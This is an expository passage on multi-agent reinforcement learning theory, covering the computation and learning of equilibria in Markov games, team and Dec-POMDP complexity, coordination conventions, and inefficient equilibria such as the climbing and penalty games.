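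This doesn't contradict the hardness of stationary CCEs. The hard games encode circuits with loops, and a stationary policy must give each wire the same number at every step. With a clock, a gate at step $h$ depends only on later steps, so each loop unrolls into a chain that ends at step $H$. For example, the gate that feeds $1-x$ back into its own input no longer requires $x=\tfrac12$, because $x$ can alternate between 0 and 1, much as the keep-or-send game has a cyclic equilibrium.

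The price is a longer policy, with 46 rules per state instead of one, or about 4,600 at a discount factor of 0.999.

The same method gives a Nash equilibrium if we can find one for each matrix game it has to solve. This is easy in zero-sum games, and in turn-based games, where one player picks its best action. Jin and colleagues conclude that time-dependent Nash equilibria of turn-based games take polynomial time to compute, as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most polynomial in the size of the game. In general-sum games with simultaneous moves, letting policies depend on time doesn't make Nash equilibria easy to compute, because the last step can be any matrix game.

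### Learning the policy from play

Backward induction requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. If the agents don't know them, they must learn by playing, and they can only learn about states they reach. Daskalakis and colleagues designed the SPoCMAR algorithm for this problem. It plays many episodes of $H$ steps each and keeps a list of the state-and-step pairs it can already reach reliably, with a joint policy for reaching each one.

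SPoCMAR works in stages, and each stage is a backward pass from step $H$ to step 1:

1. To learn about step $h$, the agents follow each stored policy for the first $h-1$ steps. They also try playing at random, in case the stored policies miss something.
2. At step $h$, each agent chooses its action with a no-regret algorithm, which needs to see only the agent's own reward. The agent adds its current estimate of the next state's value to that reward. If the pair it has reached is not yet on the list, it instead uses the largest total reward that could possibly remain.
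3. The joint actions that the agents played in a state at step $h$ become the policy there, with each recorded play equally likely. The average play of no-regret learners approximates a CCE.
4. After the backward pass, the agents test the new policy. If it often reaches pairs that are not on the list, SPoCMAR adds them and starts another stage. Otherwise it stops.

The optimistic values in step 2 lead the agents to keep heading for unexplored states while they can. When SPoCMAR stops, its policy is an approximate CCE of an imaginary game in which unexplored states give the maximum reward. A deviating agent can't do better in the real game than in the imaginary one. The policy gets almost the same reward in both games because it rarely reaches an unexplored state. So no agent can gain much by deviating in the real game.

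The agents need a shared string of random bits, even while learning, but they don't need to communicate. Each agent remembers only its own past actions, so to replay a joint action, all the agents use the shared bits to pick the same past episode, and each repeats what it did then. An earlier method, V-learning, needs shared bits only to carry out the final policy, but that policy isn't Markov.

With $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per agent, SPoCMAR needs at most about

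$$\frac{S^3A}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Daskalakis and colleagues describe the cost as linear in the number of agents, though the number of agents does not appear in this bound. Either way, it is a large improvement on earlier methods for learning Markov CCEs, which needed a number of episodes exponential in the number of agents. However, the bound is far too large to be a practical guide. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it is $10^{16}$ even before multiplying by $S^3A$.

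SPoCMAR's equilibrium holds on average over the starting state and need not be perfect.

### Rewards only in an agent's own state

Other results keep policies stationary and restrict the game instead. The gates in the hard turn-based games work because one player's reward depends on what another player does in another state. Jin and colleagues rule this out with three conditions: each player controls one state, the player receives rewards only in that state, and all rewards have the same sign.

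Under these conditions, player $i$'s value from its own state is

$$V_i^\pi=\frac{E_i(\pi_{-i})}{D(\pi)}\,r_i(\pi_i),$$

where $r_i(\pi_i)$ is its expected reward on each visit, $E_i$ depends only on the other players' policies, and $D(\pi)=\det(I-\gamma P^\pi)$ is the same for everyone. When player $i$ changes its policy, $E_i$ stays the same. So if rewards are positive, player $i$'s value changes by the same factor as the shared quantity

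$$\frac{\prod_j r_j(\pi_j)}{D(\pi)}.$$

For example, change the rewards in the keep-or-send game so that each player earns 1 for keeping and 2 for sending, and nothing in the other player's state. With $\gamma=\tfrac34$:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's value | Player 2's value | Shared quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Keep | Send | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Send | Keep | 2 | 4 | 8 |
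| Send | Send | 4.57 | 4.57 | 9.14 |

Every improvement by one player raises the shared quantity, so the players can't cycle as they do in the original game. If they take turns switching policies whenever doing so gains them more than a small amount, they reach an approximate deterministic equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$. They may not reach the best equilibrium. In the example, both players keeping and both players sending are equilibria, and the shared quantity is higher for the one with lower payoffs.

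Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard again if players can receive rewards in several states, even if no reward is negative. If each player receives rewards only in its own state, but some rewards are positive and others negative, a deterministic equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. Jin and colleagues left open whether a randomised equilibrium is easy to find in that case.

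### Networks of zero-sum games

Suppose five shops on a street each compete with their neighbours for customers. Each shop sets one price for everyone, and any customer it gains is one a neighbour loses. In such a network game, each player's reward is the sum of its rewards from separate two-player contests, and all players' rewards add up to zero.

Requiring the total to be zero would not be enough by itself. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who does nothing and pays for the other two's gains. The network structure helps because it makes shared randomness unnecessary. Take any CCE of a one-shot network game, and let each player randomise independently with the same frequencies $x_i$ as before. If player $i$ deviates to action $b$, its payoff depends only on how often each neighbour plays each action, not on how the neighbours' choices are correlated. Writing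 $\sigma$ for the CCE, we have

$$0=\sum_i\mathbb E_\sigma[u_i]\ \ge\ \sum_i\max_b u_i(b,x_{-i})\ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(x)=0.$$

The first inequality is the CCE condition, and the second holds because a best response is at least as good as $x_i$. Since both ends of the chain are zero, every player is playing a best response, so $x$ is a Nash equilibrium. A linear programme can therefore find a Nash equilibrium. The argument fails in other games, such as the crossing with the traffic light, where drivers who each went half the time independently would rather wait.

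In *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2023), Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues call this property "equilibrium collapse". They report that Kalogiannis and Panageas extended it to Markov games where a single player controls the transitions in each state. Each player's expected future payoff then depends only on the controller's action, so each matrix game in the backward induction is still a zero-sum network game. Backward induction therefore finds time-dependent Nash equilibria in polynomial time for any number of players, but Park and colleagues proved that finding stationary ones in these games is still PPAD-hard.

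### One agent controls all the transitions

Anagnostides and colleagues remove this remaining obstacle by requiring the same player to control the transitions in every state. Suppose a guard decides each night which district to patrol next, while several thieves choose targets. The guard is the single controller if the thieves' choices affect that night's losses but not where the guard goes next.

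When players improve their stationary policies by small steps, it matters whether a single player controls the transitions. The usual step follows the gradient of a player's value, which weights each state by how often play visits it now. The true gain from switching to a very different policy depends on how often play would visit each state after the switch. If a player doesn't affect the transitions, its switch leaves these frequencies unchanged. The controller's switch changes them, but they depend only on its own policy, so it can correct the mismatch by taking larger steps in states that it currently visits less often. When several players affect the transitions, the correction depends on all their policies at once, and no simple rescaling works.

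With this correction, Anagnostides and colleagues use optimistic gradient steps, in which each player uses its previous gradient to predict the next one. Ordinary gradient steps can circle around an equilibrium forever, even in a one-shot zero-sum game. If the game also has the collapse property and play can start in any state, the players reach a stationary $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the other parameters.

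Both assumptions are necessary for a general guarantee. A single controller alone is not enough. Every matrix game trivially has one because it has only one state, yet finding a Nash equilibrium of a general matrix game is PPAD-hard. The collapse property alone is not enough either, as Park and colleagues' result shows.

### A team against one adversary

In an adversarial team game, several agents receive the same reward and play against a single opponent with opposing interests. The team members randomise independently and can't coordinate during play. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gave the first algorithm that finds stationary approximate equilibria of these games in time polynomial in the size of the game, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

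In each round, the adversary computes a best response to the team's current policies by solving an MDP. Each team member then takes a small gradient step on its own policy against that response. The number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. After the last round, the algorithm keeps the team's policies from a randomly chosen round, repeating the choice a few times to make a bad pick unlikely.

The team's policy and the adversary's latest best response may not form an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the team plays heads and tails equally often, "always heads" is a best response for the adversary, but the team could then gain by changing its policy. So the algorithm solves a linear programme to find a policy for the adversary that leaves no team member with much to gain by deviating. The main part of Kalogiannis and colleagues' proof shows that such a policy exists whenever the team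 can no longer improve much by small steps against a best-responding adversary.

If the algorithm can efficiently simulate the MDP that the adversary faces, its running time depends on the total number of actions across agents, not on the number of joint actions. The proof also assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The error $\varepsilon$ is an average over starting states, so a player could gain up to $\varepsilon/\rho(s)$ by deviating when play starts in state $s$, where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting there.

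The algorithm finds an equilibrium, but it may not be a good one for the team. Finding the team's best equilibrium is intractable even in a one-shot game with two team members and one adversary.

### Two teams

Adding a second adversary makes the problem much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 16 June 2026) proves that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two teams of two players. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) independently proves the same hardness result. Both results hold for one-shot games in which all payoffs come from pairwise interactions. Since a one-shot game is a special case of a Markov game, Markov games between two teams are at least as hard.

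Unlike in the networks of shops, players on the same team in these games gain together from their interactions, so the rewards don't cancel out across the network. In 2011 Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved that computing an equilibrium is hard with three teams, but left the case of two open.

The required accuracy $\varepsilon$ matters when comparing these results with the 2022 algorithm. An algorithm whose running time grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ is polynomial in the game's size $N$ if $\varepsilon=1/N$, but it needs around $2^{4N}$ steps if $\varepsilon=2^{-N}$.

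| Sides | Error as small as $1/N^c$, for a fixed $c$ | Error as small as $2^{-N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| One player against one | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| A team against one player | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| A team against a team, two or more on each side | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The table covers one-shot games, but the polynomial-time result for a team against one player also holds for stationary equilibria of Markov games. CLS ("continuous local search") is a class of problems inside PPAD, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller. It includes finding a point where small steps no longer improve a smooth function. Such problems can be hard only at very high accuracy, because ordinary gradient steps find a rough solution quickly. By contrast, the 2026 theorems rule out any algorithm for two teams that is polynomial in $N$ and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every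 problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

With a single adversary, the team can minimise a well-defined function, the most that the adversary can win against the team's current policies. Each gradient step makes progress on that function. Two adversaries who can't coordinate face a team problem of their own, and may settle on a joint response that neither can improve alone but that is far from their best. The first team then has no single function to minimise.

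Here a single function determines everyone's payoff, and one team maximises it while the other minimises it. The hardness proof therefore could not use the gates described in the previous section, which give each player its own rewards. Instead, Anagnostides and colleagues represent each wire of a circuit by two lists of numbers, one chosen by each team. The wire carries 0 if the lists are nearly equal and 1 if they are far apart.

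A gate that outputs 1 pushes the lists apart by switching on a second PPAD-hard problem, which asks for a point in a cube where a given linear force is either close to zero or pushing against a wall of the cube. If the teams' lists nearly agreed while this problem was switched on, they would contain a solution to it. So an equilibrium must either carry the right signals through the circuit or reveal a solution to the second problem, and both are hard to find. The gates that read a wire also pull on its lists, so the proof uses many copies of each list, with enough different offsets that some copies cancel the pull.

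This first construction needs three players on one team to interact at once. Anagnostides and colleagues approximate those three-way interaction terms with many pairwise ones, and then use two players per team to represent all the variables.

Neither paper settles the case where the permitted error stays fixed, for example at 0.01, as the game grows. Anagnostides and colleagues list this case as an important open question.

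The difficulty comes from team members randomising independently, not from the contest between the teams. If the members of each team shared a source of randomness hidden from the other team, each team could act as one player. Two members with $n$ actions each would have $n^2$ joint actions, and a linear programme would solve the resulting two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time.

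## Team games as one joint decision problem

A team with no opponent has nobody to hide its choices from, so it doesn't need to randomise. If every member sees the whole state, finding the team's best joint policy means solving an ordinary MDP.

### One planner choosing for everyone

Imagine a planner who sees the state and picks an action for every agent. The planner's actions are the joint actions $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$. All agents receive the same reward $r(s,a)$, so there is a single sum to maximise, and the best achievable values satisfy

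$$V^*(s)=\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation with a joint action in place of a single agent's action, so the single-agent guarantee still holds. Some deterministic stationary joint policy is at least as good from every state as any other joint policy, including those that use shared randomness or the full history.

A deterministic joint policy assigns one joint action to each state. It splits into one policy per agent, which each agent can follow without communicating during play. A randomised joint policy may not split this way, as with the traffic light at the crossing, but the planner never needs one.

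The optimal joint policy is also a perfect equilibrium. All agents share the same reward, so if one agent could gain from some state by changing its own policy, the team's value there would exceed the optimum, which is impossible. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. Two friends who both go to the bad café are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone.

The argument needs identical rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe a looser kind of cooperation, in which agents have different rewards and try to maximise the average. A planner can still treat this as an MDP, but the optimum may not be an equilibrium. If one agent can give up 1 unit of reward so that another gains 3, the policy that maximises the average requires it to do so, but the first agent would gain by refusing.

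### The number of joint actions

The planner's reward table grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, ten agents have 9,765,625 joint actions in every state, and twenty have about $9.5\times10^{13}$. Value iteration has to compare all the joint actions in each state at each update.

Many teams have a structure that makes this comparison much faster. Suppose twenty agents, each with five actions, stand in a line, and the planner wants to maximise a sum of terms that each involve two neighbours. For each of agent 19's actions, the planner finds agent 20's best reply and records both the reply and the resulting value of the pair's term. This takes 25 comparisons and removes agent 20 from the problem. The planner adds the recorded values to the term for agents 18 and 19, removes agent 19 in the same way, and continues down the line. After $19\times25=475$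 comparisons, it can pick the first agent's best action and read off the others from the recorded replies.

Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, use this kind of message passing to plan for a whole team. Future values rarely split as neatly as immediate rewards, because each agent's influence spreads to the others through later states. Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the value function by a sum of local terms. The method saves less computation as the connections between agents get denser, because it must then consider larger groups of agents together.

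In *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023) assume a subroutine that quickly finds the best joint action for any value function of the form they allow. With it and a simulator of the game, they plan in polynomial time even when there are too many joint actions to list.

Such a subroutine doesn't always exist. Suppose 50 radio masts each choose one of two channels, and the team earns 1 for every pair of nearby masts on different channels. A list of at most 1,225 pairs describes the game, but there are $2^{50}$ joint actions, about $10^{15}$. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, prove that maximising the total payoff is NP-hard in games like this, where neighbours earn more by choosing different actions. The problem is easy when neighbours earn more by matching and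 each has two actions, even if some pairs do better matching on one action and other pairs on the other.

Games that reward matching can also be hard when players have three or more actions. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (2014) studies people who have favourite options but also gain from choosing the same option as their friends, and shows that finding the highest total payoff is NP-hard. These are all one-shot games, so the hardness applies to team Markov games with compact descriptions even with only one state.

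### When several joint actions are best

Treating the team as a single planner also hides a coordination problem that is unrelated to computation. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. A planner can pick either of the two optimal joint actions. Agents who choose separately know that both are optimal, but not which one the other will pick. If each chooses A or B with equal probability, they fail to match half the time. Ten agents who must all match would succeed only once in 512 attempts on average.

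Ties like this are common when agents are identical. If two identical robots have two jobs to do, assigning robot 1 to the first job and robot 2 to the second is as good as the reverse. The agents need to coordinate in any state where combining parts of different optimal joint actions can produce a joint action that isn't optimal. In a team game, such a combination can be arbitrarily bad. This problem can't arise in zero-sum games, because optimal policies there are interchangeable.

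Garrido-Merchán points out that ordinary performance figures may not reveal the problem. Suppose one pair of agents learns always to send the signal 0, and another pair, in a separate training run, learns always to send 1. Both pairs score perfectly, but one agent from each pair would score nothing together.

### Conventions, messages and learning

Craig Boutilier formulated the fully observed team game as a "multiagent MDP" in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996). He considered three ways for agents to agree on one of several optimal joint actions.

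The first is a convention. The designer ranks the agents and each agent's actions, and tells everyone the rankings. Among the optimal joint actions, the agents keep those that give agent 1 its highest-ranked action, then those that give agent 2 its highest-ranked remaining action, and so on until one joint action is left. Each agent can do this calculation alone and get the same answer. Ranking the agents matters for the two robots, since a rule that treated them alike would send both to the same job. A convention requires no communication during play, but the agents need common names for the actions and for one another.

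The second is communication. One agent can announce its choice before the others act, if there is time and the message gets through. Very little communication may be enough. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) presents a method in which each agent sees only the state and its own rewards, and sends one randomised bit per round to signal whether it is content. The method steers agents towards equilibria that are best by a measure the designer chooses, including in general-sum games. Under mild conditions, the expected total shortfall from the best outcome grows only logarithmically with time.

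The third is learning. In the matching game, the agents can choose at random until they match, then repeat that choice forever. On average they fail once before the first success. They can also settle each state separately, choosing A in one state and B in another. As Boutilier explains in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, agents who coordinate on an optimal joint action in each state's matrix game, with future values included in the payoffs, follow an optimal policy overall. When agents don't know the payoffs, whether they find the best joint action depends on the learning rule.

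### How the risk of a mismatch affects earlier choices

Until the agents have agreed, the planner's values are too high for states where the agents might choose mismatched actions, and for every state that leads to those states. Boutilier made this point in a later paper, *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999).

Suppose agent 1 stands at a fork and chooses a road for both agents. The safe road leads to a state that pays the team 6 at every step forever. The other leads to the matching game, which they then play forever for 10 or 0 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the fork itself pays nothing. The safe state is worth $6/(1-0.9)=60$. The value of the matching state depends on how the agents coordinate:

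| How the agents choose in the matching state | Value of the matching state | Better road | Value of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a convention, as the planner assumes | 100 | Matching | 90 |
| At random every time | 50 | Safe | 54 |
| At random until they match, then the same again | 90.9 | Matching | 81.8 |

For the last row, let $U$ be the value before the first match. With probability 1/2, the agents match and get 10 at that step and every later one, which is worth 100. Otherwise they get nothing and try again at the next step, so $U=\tfrac12\cdot100+\tfrac12\cdot0.9\,U$, which gives $U\approx90.9$.

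The planner's calculation would give the wrong road for agents who always choose at random. Even agents who learn should take the safe road if they are impatient enough, with a discount factor below 1/3, because the early failures then outweigh the later successes.

Boutilier solves this by adding the status of the coordination mechanism to the state. In this example, one extra bit records whether the agents have matched yet. Value iteration on the enlarged state space then gives the right value for each branch, so the agents can decide whether a coordination problem is worth facing.

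### Private observations

The reduction to an MDP assumes that every agent sees the whole state. If each agent instead receives private observations, the problem becomes a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP). An agent's policy can then depend only on what that agent has observed so far. The planner can still choose the policies in advance, but can't see the state during play.

Garrido-Merchán gives a one-step example. A victim is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door, scores −10 if both enter the other door, and is penalized if they split up.

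| Penalty for splitting up | Both follow their own signals | Both always enter the same fixed door | A planner who sees both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.36 | 0 | 6 |
| −20 | −0.4 | 0 | 6 |

With the larger penalty, the rescuers do best to ignore their signals, which are as accurate as before, because following them would split the pair 32% of the time. A planner who sees both signals never splits the pair, so pooling the information is worth 6 points.

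Chu and Halpern (2001) show in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy* that finding the best policies is hard even when two agents act once each. They turn a standard NP-hard problem into a team game. The problem is to choose true-or-false values for variables so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition has three options, such as "$x$ is true", "$y$ is false" or "$z$ is true", and is met if at least one of them holds. In the game, chance picks a condition and one of its options. Agent 1 sees only which variable that option mentions, and sets its value. Agent 2 sees only the condition, and names one of its three options. The team gets 3 if agent 2 names the option that chance picked and agent 1's value makes it hold, and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 names the right option a third of the time, so the team can average at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if agent 1's values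 solve the original problem. Chu and Halpern add that getting within a fixed fraction of the optimum is also hard.

The problem gets much harder over many steps. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) proved that for two or more agents, deciding whether any joint policy can reach a given total reward is NEXP-complete when the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states. NEXP is like NP, except that the proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. A policy can be that long because it needs an action for every possible sequence of observations.

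Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, which asks whether tiles of given types can cover a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, a binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses 1 if the answers break a rule, such as by giving incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares or different tiles for the same square. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the team can be sure of losing nothing only if both agents follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. A grid with $2^{20}$ squares on each side has about $10^{12}$ squares, but the game lasts only about 80 steps. The game also needs few states, because the environment tracks only how the two squares are related.

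This hardness is unconditional, because NEXP is known to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. No such algorithm can therefore solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. NP-hardness and PPAD-hardness rule out polynomial-time algorithms only under the unproven assumption that those classes contain problems with no such algorithm. With a single agent, the same problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though probably exponential time. A single agent can summarise its history as a probability for each state, but a team member must also predict what its partners will do, which depends on observations it never saw.

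The problem is just as hard in the worst case when the agents' observations together reveal the state. To prove this for three agents, it is enough to add a third agent to a hard two-agent problem. The new agent sees everything but has only one action and cannot tell the others what it sees. Bernstein and colleagues left the two-agent case open in 2000, and Garrido-Merchán credits their 2002 paper with showing that this case is just as hard. The problem drops to NP-complete if each agent fully observes its own part of the world, no agent affects another's part, and only the reward connects them.

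If agents can broadcast everything they observe without using time or energy, they can act as one planner again, but messages usually take one or the other. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they studied, although it can improve the team's performance. In the worst case, messages may take more time or energy than they are worth, which leaves the agents with the original problem.

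## Inefficient equilibria in cooperative games

The agents in a team game want the same thing, but they can still be in equilibrium at a joint policy much worse than their best one. An equilibrium only rules out improvements that one agent can make alone, and some improvements require two or more agents to change together. For example, if two friends who want to meet are both going to the worse of two cafés, neither gains by switching alone, though both would gain by switching together.

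This is a different problem from choosing among several optimal joint actions. Here the agents may be perfectly coordinated, but on the wrong thing.

### A game with three equilibria

Two agents start in a low state, where each can stay or move:

| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays | 1, and play remains in the low state | 0, and play remains in the low state |
| Agent 1 moves | 0, and play remains in the low state | 0, and play goes to the high state |

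The high state pays the team 2 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$.

If both agents move, the low state is worth $0.9\times20=18$, the best the team can do. If both always stay, it is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. Always staying is also an equilibrium, because an agent that moves alone earns nothing at that step and leaves the team in the low state, which gives $0.9\times10=9$ instead of 10.

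A third equilibrium is random. Suppose each agent moves with probability $p$, and let $V$ be the value of the low state. If agent 1 stays, the team earns 1 when agent 2 also stays, and play remains in the low state either way. If agent 1 moves, the team reaches the high state with probability $p$. Agent 1 must be indifferent between the two, so

$$V=(1-p)+0.9V\qquad\text{and}\qquad V=18p+0.9(1-p)V.$$

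The first equation gives $V=10(1-p)$. Substituting this into the second gives $9p^2+10p-1=0$, so $p\approx0.092$ and $V\approx9.08$. The game has no other stationary equilibrium. An agent randomises only if its partner moves with exactly this probability, so the partner must be randomising too. If one agent always moves while the other always stays, the team gets nothing, and the mover would do better by staying.

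If both agents move with the same probability $p$, the low state is worth

$$\frac{(1-p)^2+18p^2}{0.1+0.9p^2}.$$

This is 10 at $p=0$, falls to 9.08 at the random equilibrium, returns to 10 at $p=0.2$, and rises to 18 at $p=1$. So agents who start by always staying and gradually raise $p$ do worse at first, and moving together is better than staying only once $p$ exceeds 0.2.

### No limit on the loss

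Now suppose the reward in the high state is $R$ instead of 2. Moving together is worth $9R$, but staying is still worth 10 and remains an equilibrium, because a player who moves alone never reaches the high state. With $R=1{,}000$, the team can be stuck at 10 when it could have 9,000.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, make the same point with a single state. In terms of rewards, the team loses $a$ at each step if both agents choose action 1, gains $a$ if both choose action 2, and loses $a+1$ if they differ. Both choosing action 1 is an equilibrium, but it falls short of the optimum by $2a/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without bound in $a$. A deviation by one agent lowers the reward by only 1 per step, however much a joint deviation would raise it.

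However, the equilibrium also becomes more fragile as the loss grows. When the reward in the high state is 2, an agent should move if it expects its partner to move with a probability above 0.092 at each step. When the reward is 1,000, this threshold falls to about 0.0001, so the agents keep staying only if each is almost certain that the other will stay. A penalty for moving alone makes the equilibrium less fragile. If the team loses 1,000 when only one agent moves, the threshold rises to about 0.085.

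### Person-by-person optimality

Economists and control engineers have studied this problem as "team theory", which concerns people who share a goal but may have different information. A joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own policy. It is team optimal if no joint change can improve the result. *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems* (2013) notes that person-by-person optimality is analogous to a Nash equilibrium with a single payoff. In a team Markov game, person-by-person optimality and Nash equilibrium are the same.

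Every team optimum is person-by-person optimal. Roy Radner showed in 1962 that the converse also holds for some static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. If the team's cost is smooth and strictly convex, and some further technical conditions hold, the only person-by-person optimum is the team optimum (as recounted in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015).

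A simple example shows why smoothness matters. Two people are carrying a table, and their ends are $x$ and $y$ centimetres above the right height. Suppose the cost is

$$3|x-y|+|x+y|,$$

where the first term penalises tilting the table. At $x=y=1$ the cost is 2. If one person lowers an end by a small amount $d$, the tilt adds $3d$ and the better height saves only $d$, so neither wants to move alone. Yet if both lower their ends by 1, the cost is 0. Now square both terms, so that the cost is $3(x-y)^2+(x+y)^2$. At $x=y=1$ the cost is 4, and lowering one end to 0.9 reduces it to 3.64, because a slight tilt now costs almost nothing. If the two take turns adjusting their ends, they reach the right height.

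Both cost functions are convex, but only the one with squares is smooth. With a smooth convex cost, a point that no small individual change can improve is the global minimum.

Radner's theorem is especially useful when costs are quadratic and the uncertain quantities are jointly normal. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) notes that the optimal rules are then affine, so each member multiplies its observations by fixed numbers and adds a constant. Affine rules may not be optimal when one member's action affects what another sees. Gupta and colleagues describe a small problem of this kind by Hans Witsenhausen, in which the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal but the optimal rules are not linear.

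Radner's theorem doesn't rule out inefficient equilibria in team Markov games. Actions in these games are usually discrete, such as staying or moving. Randomising gives the agents a continuous choice, but the theorem's convex cost corresponds to a concave team value, and the value is not concave in the agents' probabilities. In the two-state game it dips between $p=0$ and $p=1$, which a concave function can't do.

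### The price of improving one agent at a time

Some planning methods accept person-by-person optimality to save computation. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) proposes a form of policy iteration that improves one agent's action at a time while holding the others fixed. With ten agents and five actions each, an improvement step compares 50 actions per state instead of 9,765,625 joint actions.

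The policies never get worse, but the method can stop at a joint policy that is only "agent-by-agent optimal", Bertsekas's name for a person-by-person optimum in this setting. It would stop immediately if it started from "both stay" in the two-state game. Bertsekas speculates that this rarely happens when the method starts from a simple rule, since such a rule is unlikely to be agent-by-agent optimal already.

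*Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2020) gives an extreme case in which a shared constraint links the agents' choices. Suppose several departments must divide a budget exactly. No department can change its own share without changing the total, so every division is agent-by-agent optimal, however wasteful. This particular problem doesn't arise in an ordinary Markov game, because each agent can choose any of its actions regardless of what the others choose.

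Testing changes by pairs of agents would catch more bad equilibria. With ten agents and five actions each, there are 40 ways for one agent to change its action in a given state and 720 ways for exactly two agents to change theirs. But some improvements require all ten agents to change actions, and ruling those out means checking every joint action.

### The climbing and penalty games

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced two small matrix games that have become standard tests of whether agents can avoid inferior equilibria. Each matrix entry is the reward that both agents receive.

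The climbing game is:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two deterministic equilibria, worth 11 and 7. The cell worth 5 is not an equilibrium, because the row agent can switch to action 2 and raise the reward to 6. *QSIM* (2026), which uses the game with its rows in a different order, wrongly lists this cell as a local optimum.

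The name fits because the agents can climb from a payoff of 5 to 6 to 7 by changing one action at a time. They can't reach 11 this way, because one agent would have to play action 1 alone, which gives the team a payoff of -30. If they play the game forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the two equilibria have values of 110 and 70.

Action 1 also looks bad to an agent that doesn't know what its partner will do. If the column agent picks each action a third of the time, the row agent's average payoffs from actions 1, 2 and 3 are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the best action as "shadowed", because its value is visible only when the partner plays it often. If the column agent plays action 1 with probability $q$ and action 2 otherwise, the row agent's best reply is action 2 when $q$ is below 0.19, action 3 when $q$ is between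 0.19 and 0.73, and action 1 only when $q$ is above 0.73.

The penalty game has a parameter $k\le0$:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row plays 3 | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

This game has two optimal equilibria, each worth 10, and a safer one worth 2. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, the safe action is best if $k$ is below −8.

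The climbing game has only one best joint action, so agents who know the payoffs know what to aim for, but they get low payoffs if they switch to it one at a time. The penalty game adds the problem of choosing between two best joint actions, since agents who aim for different ones get $k$.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) tests algorithms with $k$ between −100 and 0 and explains that agents can get stuck at "risk-free" equilibria, where a deviation by either agent lowers the reward only slightly. The equilibrium worth 2 in the penalty game fits this description, since the agents get 0 if either deviates alone, but the equilibrium worth 7 in the climbing game doesn't, since they get −30 if either switches to action 1. Researchers still use both games, for example in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

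### Taking turns removes the trap

In a turn-based team game, every perfect equilibrium is optimal. The proof applies single-agent policy improvement to the planner who chooses for the whole team.

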